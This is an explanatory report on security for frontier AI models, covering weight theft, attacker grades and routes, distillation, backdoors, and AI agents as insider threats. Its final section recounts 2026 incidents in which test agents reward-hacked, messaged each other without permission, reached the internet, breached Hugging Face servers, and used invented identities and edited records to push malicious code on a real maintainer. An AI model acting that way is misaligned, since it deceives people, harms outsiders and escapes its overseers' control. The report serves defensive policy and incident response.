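# Security protocols limited to the most advanced AI models: what they would cover and whom they would bind

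## What would these protocols protect, and why limit them to the most advanced models?

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models that existed when its developer built it. Since 2023, several governments, research institutes and AI companies have proposed security standards that would apply only to frontier models and the organisations that hold them. Everyone else would stay under the rules that already apply to businesses generally. The proposals differ in detail but would protect much the same things: the files that make up the model, the unpublished know-how behind it, and the developer's control over the machines that run it.

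### What a thief would get

Developers build these models by deep learning, a method in which software learns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. Data passes through layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, describes the main stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses and trains it to refuse harmful requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

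Training produces a set of files containing the weights. The developer keeps some copies in storage and loads others onto chips in the data centres that serve customers. A cloud company often owns these data centres. Customers of a closed model never receive the files. They send a request over the internet, and the provider's machines compute an answer and send it back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files for anyone to download.

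Model weights are the obvious target for theft because they are so expensive to produce. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness for AI-related threats, describes them as the joint product of computing power, processed data and algorithmic refinements. Whoever acquires them can in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. However, a thief without the costly hardware needed to run a large model can do little with its weights.

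A thief with the hardware to run the model would also escape most of the developer's safeguards. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs on the developer's servers, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can undo them, as Bengio and colleagues report of open-weight models. No one can recall a stolen copy or push a fix to it. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief, unlike a legitimate developer, has no reputation, customers or legal standing to lose by using the model recklessly.

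Security concerns who can copy, alter or command a model. Stopping an ordinary user from getting help with a weapon is a different problem, because that user has legitimate access and the difficulty lies in deciding what the model should answer. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) puts security controls, including the protection of weights, under one heading and preventing and monitoring misuse under another. The two are still connected, because a theft would undo much of the work that went into the filters against misuse.

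*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that companies use internally, warns that intruders could tamper with weights as well as exfiltrate them (copy them out of a protected system without authorisation), and that a model at work inside a company could itself become an insider threat. That last possibility looked less remote after July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Most of the proposals were written with human thieves in mind, but security protocols now plainly also need to keep a model under its operator's control.

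### How the frontier became the dividing line

The idea of singling out the most capable models took shape in 2023. In July, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington research institute, proposed thresholds for frontier models and minimum cybersecurity standards for data centres capable of producing them efficiently. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Leung and colleagues, 2023) made the wider case for government intervention and defined frontier models as highly capable general models whose dangerous capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety.

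Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, argued in *Frontier Model Security* the same year that such models and the research behind them need protection "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies", because future systems could upend economic and military relations between states. It wanted governments to treat the sector somewhat like critical infrastructure. The measures would begin as voluntary arrangements, and government purchasing rules or regulation could later make them compulsory.

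The UK government published its own list on 27 October 2023, five days before it hosted the AI Safety Summit. It addressed the list to "a very small number of AI organisations" and said that it did not expect the many lower-risk developers to consider such a wide range of measures. It explained that policy should be proportionate and that capability is the main driver of risk. The list offered options and had no legal force.

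Companies readily adopted the security part. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the documents in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. It found weight security in 11 of them and explicit capability thresholds in nine. By 2026 the question had become a serious issue in federal policy. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on the most capable systems on 2 June, one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

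### The two claims behind a narrow standard

Supporters describe such a standard as narrowly tailored, meaning limited to the models, assets and threats that justify the burden. For example, a rule might cover only a handful of models, protect only their weights, and address only attackers above a certain strength. Whatever the exact limits, the case for the standard rests on a claim about harm and a claim about cost.

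One argument for limiting the protocols to the most advanced models is that theft or sabotage does more harm when the model is more capable. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says that more capable models could become more valuable targets for adversaries who want to use them for their own purposes. Tests provide some evidence for the argument. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. A thief would remove those safeguards. But nobody has observed the harm done by a stolen frontier model, so the argument extrapolates from what models can do in tests.

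In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent benchmarks. Stealing a closed model that is no better than an open-weight one gains a thief very little, apart from any special skill or private data its developer has trained into it. Most of the public danger from theft therefore comes from closed models that are more capable than the best open-weight ones, which is another reason to set the threshold for protection high and to keep raising it as open-weight models improve. If the gap holds, a model worth stealing today will have an open-weight equal in about a year, and money spent guarding it against a foreign intelligence service after that would be largely wasted.

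One argument for limiting the protocols to the most advanced models is that protection against states is too expensive to require of every developer. RAND, a US research institute, grades attackers on a scale from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and most of the expense comes from defending against the upper end. According to Bengio and colleagues, closing the present gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, personnel and the security of buildings. Developers could make some improvements quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years, and private companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold. A university laboratory or a young company cannot do this alone, and it is doubtful that even the largest developers can.

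People who make the cost argument sometimes overlook that it justifies exempting small developers only from protection against state attackers, not from basic measures. Anthropic recommended "two-party control", under which no employee has standing access to critical systems and each must ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason. The company thought that even new AI laboratories without large resources could manage this. If that is right, it makes sense to set a basic standard for many developers and a demanding one for a few.

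### Has anyone stolen a model?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. That finding still appears to hold for frontier models in early December 2026, but for model weights in general it needs qualifying because of what happened that autumn at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 business customers.

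Fireworks discovered an intrusion on 6 October 2026. Investigators attributed it to a well-known criminal group seeking money, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Later that month, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. On 24 October they moved from there into the company's development systems and ran their own job. In an updated notice on 9 November, Fireworks said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Secrets" here means passwords and digital keys.

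Other accounts of the notice are more specific. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese-language summary, lists a few customers' unfinished model weights among the data the attackers accessed, and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also mentions model weights. The reports differ on the timing. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the early October breach, while 杨 places the wider loss of customer data in the later one.

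Outsiders did reach somebody's weights, but it is unclear whether they took a usable model, and these reports give no indication that the weights belonged to a frontier developer. The criminals seem to have been after access tokens, the digital keys that let a customer use a model, which 杨 says they aimed to steal and resell on underground markets. The episode shows that hosting firms hold weights worth protecting and that ordinary criminals can get near them, but it is poor evidence of what a state could take from a leading laboratory.

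The lack of publicly known thefts of frontier models is also weak evidence of security, because a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace and a company that noticed a theft might have reasons to keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, and they note that some developers have made no public security commitments.

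Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based AI firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Even perfect security for the weights would not prevent distillation, and a rival who can learn enough from a model's outputs has less need to steal its weights.

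### Too much, or too little?

Anthropic's own 2023 proposal offers some support for the view that ordinary security rules already suffice. Anthropic called two existing standards for secure software, one of them from the US standards agency NIST, "largely translatable" to AI, since making and releasing a model closely resembles making and releasing any other software. Regulators also have examples to copy. RAND drew lessons for AI from seven security compliance regimes in US industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The Fireworks breaches fit this view too, because the attackers used stolen credentials and a compromised supplier, both familiar to security staff in any industry.

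This objection is right that much of a frontier protocol would be ordinary security done with unusual thoroughness, but it is less persuasive about how strong that security needs to be. A company can replace a stolen password or patch a flaw in its software, but a stolen model goes on working for whoever has it. Businesses also tend to spend on security in proportion to what they themselves could lose, and Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create. The disagreement is over whether state-backed theft is a realistic prospect and whether a stolen model could do grave harm to outsiders. Anyone who rejects either claim has little reason to want more than the existing rules.

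The opposite view is that every developer needs rules written for AI. The UK government partly conceded this in 2023, when it said that safety matters throughout the sector and that some of its listed practices could be relevant to organisations away from the frontier. Better evidence came in autumn 2026, by which time Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had dealt with several cases in which criminals hijacked a company's access to AI models. A frontier-only standard would not have helped most of the victims. Greig reports that they included companies in finance, retail, technology and transport, with fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations.

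But these losses fall mainly on the careless companies and their customers. The companies have a commercial reason to be more careful, and general law on fraud and data protection covers much of the rest. A stolen frontier model could harm people with no connection to its developer. This is the best justification for treating frontier models separately, but it holds only as long as less advanced models cannot do comparable harm.

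The Fireworks case is evidence against binding only a few famous developers, because the October attackers came in through a supplier. Frontier developers also rent machines from cloud companies, so a standard that covers their models has to cover every place where the weights are held. Such a standard can apply to very few models and still bind many firms. CNAS would have put its minimum requirements on the data centres themselves, and Anthropic wanted purchasing rules that covered cloud providers.

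## Who would attack an advanced AI model, and by what routes?

The criminals who broke into Fireworks AI seem to have wanted access tokens to resell. A foreign intelligence service would have other aims and far more money, and a protocol that stops the criminals might not slow it down. The usual terms for comparing such attackers come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which lists the ways of stealing a model and estimates who could use each one.

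### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attacks by operational capacity (OC), a rough measure of the people, money, time and existing access behind them. Because a grade applies to an operation rather than to the group behind it, a skilled hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks companies indiscriminately but may reach OC3 when it spends months on one target. An operation at any grade can do everything that lower-grade operations can. The last two columns of the table show how many of RAND's 38 attack routes would give an operation at each grade a better than 20% chance of success, and how many would give it a better than 60% chance.

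| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Routes above 20% | Routes above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | Lone professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 15 | 2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | 29 | 13 |
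| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | 37 | 18 |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people with exceptional skills, several years | Up to $1 billion | 38 | 29 |

RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures overlap only in part. A disgruntled researcher has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but can already reach systems that an outside team would need months to get into. RAND treats one irretrievable leak of a leading model as established and a second as arguable, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

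RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* names Microsoft, the US State Department and American telecommunications companies as recent victims of Chinese operations. No public evidence shows whether a state has ever mounted an OC5 operation against an AI developer.

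Some people nevertheless think developers should prepare for one. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) take OC5 as their main adversary: about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. They have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company's best model would be worth more for speeding up research than for serving customers, and a rival state would have strong reasons to acquire it or to stop others from having it.

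Training a leading model from scratch has recently cost less than a billion dollars, so a billion-dollar attack makes sense mainly for a state that lacks the chips or know-how to build its own model, or that wants to hold a rival back. Such a state would spend less than that on a single attack, though. RAND points out that governments maintain hacking tools and networks for many operations, so each additional one costs them far less than building the capability did.

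### The 38 routes

RAND's list covers much more than hacking. Fifteen of the routes are ordinary digital intrusions: exploiting software flaws, using someone else's credentials, attacking the system that controls access, or finding a less protected copy of the data. Five are specific to AI, including tampering with machine-learning software and reconstructing a model from its answers. Three involve data or networks that are hard to reach, such as machines with no outside connection. Seven require physical access, from planting a device to a military takeover of the building. Three go through suppliers. The remaining five target people, such as through bribery, extortion or placing an agent in a job at the company.

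RAND found real-world examples of the vast majority of these methods, though most of the examples come from attacks on other kinds of organisation. If a method had no public example, RAND kept it on the list only if several experts said such attacks had happened or most of those who commented thought the method was likely to emerge.

The largest jump in the table's counts comes between OC2 and OC3, well below the level of states. A lone professional (OC2) has a better than 60% chance of succeeding by only two routes, exploiting software that the victim has failed to update and tricking employees. A crime syndicate or insider (OC3) has that chance by 13 routes, including previously unknown software flaws, compromised suppliers and bribery. RAND recommends protecting against any route on which the attacker's chance exceeds 20%, so a developer that ignores states still has to protect against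 29 of the 38.

Nine routes of attack are probably open only to states. (RAND gives the number as eight in its text and about a dozen in its summary chart, but counting from its scores gives nine.) These routes include reading the faint signals that equipment gives off, breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, armed break-ins and placing agents on the staff. Better software does little against most of them. Defending against them takes guards, special buildings, hardware and vetting, which helps explain why protection against states costs so much more.

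### How much trust the estimates deserve

RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six government national security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. They scored the routes from 1, a chance of up to 20%, to 5, a chance above 80%. RAND then showed them its draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue with one another. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes. The published figures are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion, not calculated averages.

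A score is the chance that one operation will succeed at one step toward the weights, not the chance of stealing a model. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with basic protections, plus any specific defence the route is meant to defeat. A theft would need several steps in a row, and a well-defended developer should do better than the scores imply. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 89% of the time.

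The experts mostly agreed about digital intrusions and about the three lower grades, OC1 to OC3. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical access, suppliers and human spies. This is a problem for anyone designing a frontier standard, because the expensive requirements rest on the least certain estimates. The experts did agree that insiders are a serious risk at any company.

RAND thinks its scores may well be too low. Many of the national security experts said that the great majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions go undetected for years. This is plausible, but it means that outsiders have to take much of the case for OC5 on trust. The scores are also more than two years old, and RAND marked seven routes as ones that could change very quickly: tricking employees, cracking passwords and all five AI-specific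 methods. The ranking of attackers is probably sound, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

### What the attacker wants

RAND considered only the theft or imitation of weights, whereas Thiergart and colleagues consider how to keep a developer's assets secret, unaltered and available. Their draft also treats an AI model as a kind of insider threat if it tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems. The attacker's aim matters because a defence against one kind of harm can be useless against another.

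An attacker who wants to copy a frontier model's weights has to move terabytes of data. RAND notes that the size of the files makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A developer can watch for large transfers or physically limit how fast data can leave.

Those limits do not protect research knowledge. RAND observes that a model's design is a much smaller piece of information than its weights, small enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many more employees need to know it. A competitor with plenty of chips might prefer such algorithmic insights to weights, because it could use them in every later model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 US prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked at Google with taking secret AI research and passing it to two companies in China.

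An attacker might alter the model instead of stealing it. A state could tamper with the weights or the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that has no effect until the attacker uses it. Nevo, who also led the RAND study, gives the example in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* of a foreign adversary that plants backdoors for use in wartime. These would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to look for them. Nevo worries in particular about AI systems that defend computer networks, since a compromised one would make those networks less safe. An attacker planting a backdoor needs to make only a small change and does not have to extract anything. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no one can yet reliably detect malicious material that a sophisticated adversary has put in training data.

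An attacker could also destroy work by wiping weights, corrupting experiments or disabling a data centre. This would appeal to a state that has fallen behind and can't use a stolen model, or that fears what a rival will do with a new one. Thiergart and colleagues propose one set of construction requirements for sites that guard only against the theft of weights and keys, and another for sites that also guard against sabotage and the theft of research. A standard that covers only the copying of weights is cheaper to meet, but it leaves out attacks that could do as much damage.

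### Copying a model without breaking in

A company can distill a stronger model without breaking into any systems, by sending it large numbers of requests and using the responses as training material. It can also have the stronger model grade the responses of the model it is training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in breach of the terms of service.

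Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it found that laboratories there were buying access from resellers who run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. In February 2026 the company attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

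Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026). That is about 27 interactions per account per day, which a busy human customer could easily match, so a provider that looks at accounts one at a time will miss a campaign like this. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that send near-identical requests on the same narrow subject.

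Google has also reported a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI has complained to Congress about DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. The joint advisory that US security agencies issued on 8 September described billions of tokens (pieces of words) extracted since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six named companies' strategy. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, eSecurity Planet reports.

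These accusations all come from competitors of the Chinese companies or from the US government, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. When Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its K3, he did not explain how the government knew. But Anthropic described its attribution methods in some detail, and several companies have independently reported the same behaviour, so it is reasonable to accept that mass querying took place.

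How much distillation helped is much less certain. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months, according to Just Security. But better research and more chips would also narrow the lead, and nobody has publicly separated these causes. Kratsios himself argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time, Axios reports.

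RAND's experts gave even an OC5 operation only a 40 to 60% chance of success with distillation, and a crime syndicate 20 to 40%. Those estimates now look too low, at least if success means improving one's own model rather than reproducing someone else's. The OC scale also fits distillers poorly, because they mainly need chips and skilled AI researchers, not hackers. Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query, so a developer that keeps its best model for internal use avoids the problem. A developer that sells access has to rely on identity checks, monitoring and changes to what the model reveals.

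In October 2026 two members of the US House, Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would direct NIST to develop voluntary standards and best practices for preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. The bill would also set up a roundtable of government and industry to write voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure. Harrigan argues that rivals can stay 6 to 12 months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the spending, then overtake them if the US market falters.

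As Johnson describes it, the bill's scope depends on the attacker rather than the model. It covers organisations headquartered in one of the four countries, those directed by a company based there, and any others that NIST's director designates. It would cover a Chinese firm that distilled a modest model, but not a European firm that distilled the most advanced one, unless the director designated that firm. This scope may suit foreign policy, but it is limited in a different way from a standard based on capability.

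The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier, stronger bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, by 43 votes to none after a session on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would require the government to assess distillation attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the aim but wants changes so that the law doesn't discourage legitimate research. NIST would face the same difficulty, because distillation is lawful and common and only the circumstances make it an attack.

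### Do AI tools lift weaker attackers?

RAND grades attackers by the people, money and time they have, and AI agents can partly substitute for all three. If agents make a lone professional (OC2) as dangerous as a crime syndicate, a standard written to stop OC2 attackers would soon be out of date.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were taking automated tools that security testers had built for their own work and running them with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC added that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, and that the tools offered nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain.

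On this evidence, AI had so far increased the number of attacks more than the capability of the attackers. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made much the same point three weeks earlier. He said the danger was that attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on an enormous scale, not that AI had created new methods (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). More attacks still matter to a developer, because a defence that stops one attempt may fail against hundreds.

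A week after its November report, the NCSC had stronger evidence that capability was rising too. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, although the institute had planted no flaw for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". Finding unknown flaws is one of the skills that separate OC3 from OC2 in RAND's scores, although the models were attacking a test network rather than a frontier developer's.

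AI should help attackers most with routes that run through software. RAND gives criminal syndicates (OC3) a better than 60% chance of success on 13 routes. Ten of these depend on software, accounts or suppliers, and only planted devices, bribery and extortion clearly require someone on site or pressure on a person. A lone professional with good AI tools could therefore come close to a syndicate's capabilities. AI is unlikely to give syndicates the capabilities of a state intelligence service soon, because eight of the nine routes open only to states depend on physical access, special equipment, planted employees or government powers.

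Defenders have the same tools, and Horne says AI is helping software makers find and fix flaws faster than ever. Frontier developers can also use their own strongest models before anyone else. Nevo still expects attackers to benefit sooner, because they can try a new tool immediately while a company has to test and approve it. Developers may not have long to adjust. Just Security reports an AI Security Institute estimate that, in mid-2026, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap holds, then sometime between about April and July 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good as those that solved the test.

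## What if the AI system itself breaks the security rules?

A model that can find unknown flaws in other people's networks can also find them in the network where its developer trains and tests it. Security protocols written to stop human thieves now have to cover the model as well, because developers run frontier models as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and can run code, use accounts and contact other machines. An agent already runs inside the developer's network, so defences that only keep outsiders out do not restrain it.

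The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lists misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) as a threat but has no specific measures against them. The US and Australian governments issued more detailed guidance after two incidents in July 2026. Both incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, and both operators published accounts of what went wrong.

### How OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face

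OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep an agent away from the company's other systems and, for many tasks, from the internet. The trouble began during ordinary training, two months before the attack. On 8 May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. The agent tried at length to get online and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately began to read and answer such notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission.

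An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not learn how much it mattered. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test that was still running, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI revoked their access, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

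The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software. Agents searched online for the solutions instead of solving the problems as intended, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July other agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

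Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It did not connect the intrusion with its own tests until 20 July, and it told the public on 21 July. OpenAI at first described the more capable of the two models involved as a "pre-release model", then said a week later that it was a research prototype it had never planned to release. The prototype did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers, played a smaller part.

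OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to four patterns. The agents engaged in reward hacking (getting a good score in ways the developer did not intend), rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible, communicated without permission, and took on one another's goals. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO". Others refused to take part. The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores, because most of them already had the right answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it.

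OpenAI had also left off the protections built into its public products, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also did not run its automated monitors on these tests. These monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI refined its monitoring methods after studying this incident.

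Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the summer's incidents were a stunt to advertise the new models' power. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, which the victim detected and announced before OpenAI had made the connection. The explanation of the models' behaviour relies more on OpenAI's word, though the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings and two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the behaviour themselves. OpenAI's account is also unflattering to the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from it that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

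OpenAI shut down the prototype and locked away its weights. It also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also stopped work on Astra, its next model. Tests had suggested that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk framework, and work was to resume only on more secure systems, according to Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

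### The British test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident later that month. To compare two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability, it ran seven models through them a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

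Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This figure is a poor guide to how often the model would do so elsewhere. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The runs were also not independent, because some agents picked up accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left for them. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

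The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world. But AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert and not because of any technical barrier.

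AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Like OpenAI, AISI says the agent kept pursuing a very hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but in others agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. AISI had also given the agents open internet access, had no system designed to monitor the test live, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. It cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

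AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that the test would reflect what a human attacker could do. The agents misused that access rather than breaking out of the sandbox. Better isolation would have helped OpenAI, but AISI needed tighter limits on the access it permitted and a person or automated system monitoring how the agents used it.

Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that models had left their test environments and hacked real organisations or websites that summer (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many researchers at frontier companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of such escapes. Nobody has confirmed a number that high, but people inside the companies can't rule it out.

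### The ten American practices

In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and CAISSI, a centre within NIST, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents of this kind. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* arranges the practices in five stages. The agencies use "super intelligence" (SI), the US government's preferred term for AI.

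| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
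| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The technical controls begin with "least privilege", the security rule that no one should have more access than the task needs. The agencies want developers to run agents on machines that they use once and discard, block unapproved communication between agents, and permit network access only to listed destinations. They also want developers to pay special attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. The agencies say developers should tell agents plainly what is out of bounds, build a way to stop them quickly, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

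Preparing for an incident means agreeing in advance how to grade its severity, holding drills, and giving outsiders a way to report that an agent has reached their systems. The agencies also recommend independent auditors. Johnson notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already use outside reviewers, but critics complain that the companies rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and ask why they don't hire established security firms. The critics have a point when it comes to checking whether a network is sealed, but judging why a model tried to leave it takes different skills, and the nonprofits may well be better at that.

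In the fourth practice, the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors, because there is far too much data for people to read. A workable compromise is to have AI systems read the data and people decide how to respond to alerts. The American guidance takes a similar approach for executives, who should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project once they know the risks.

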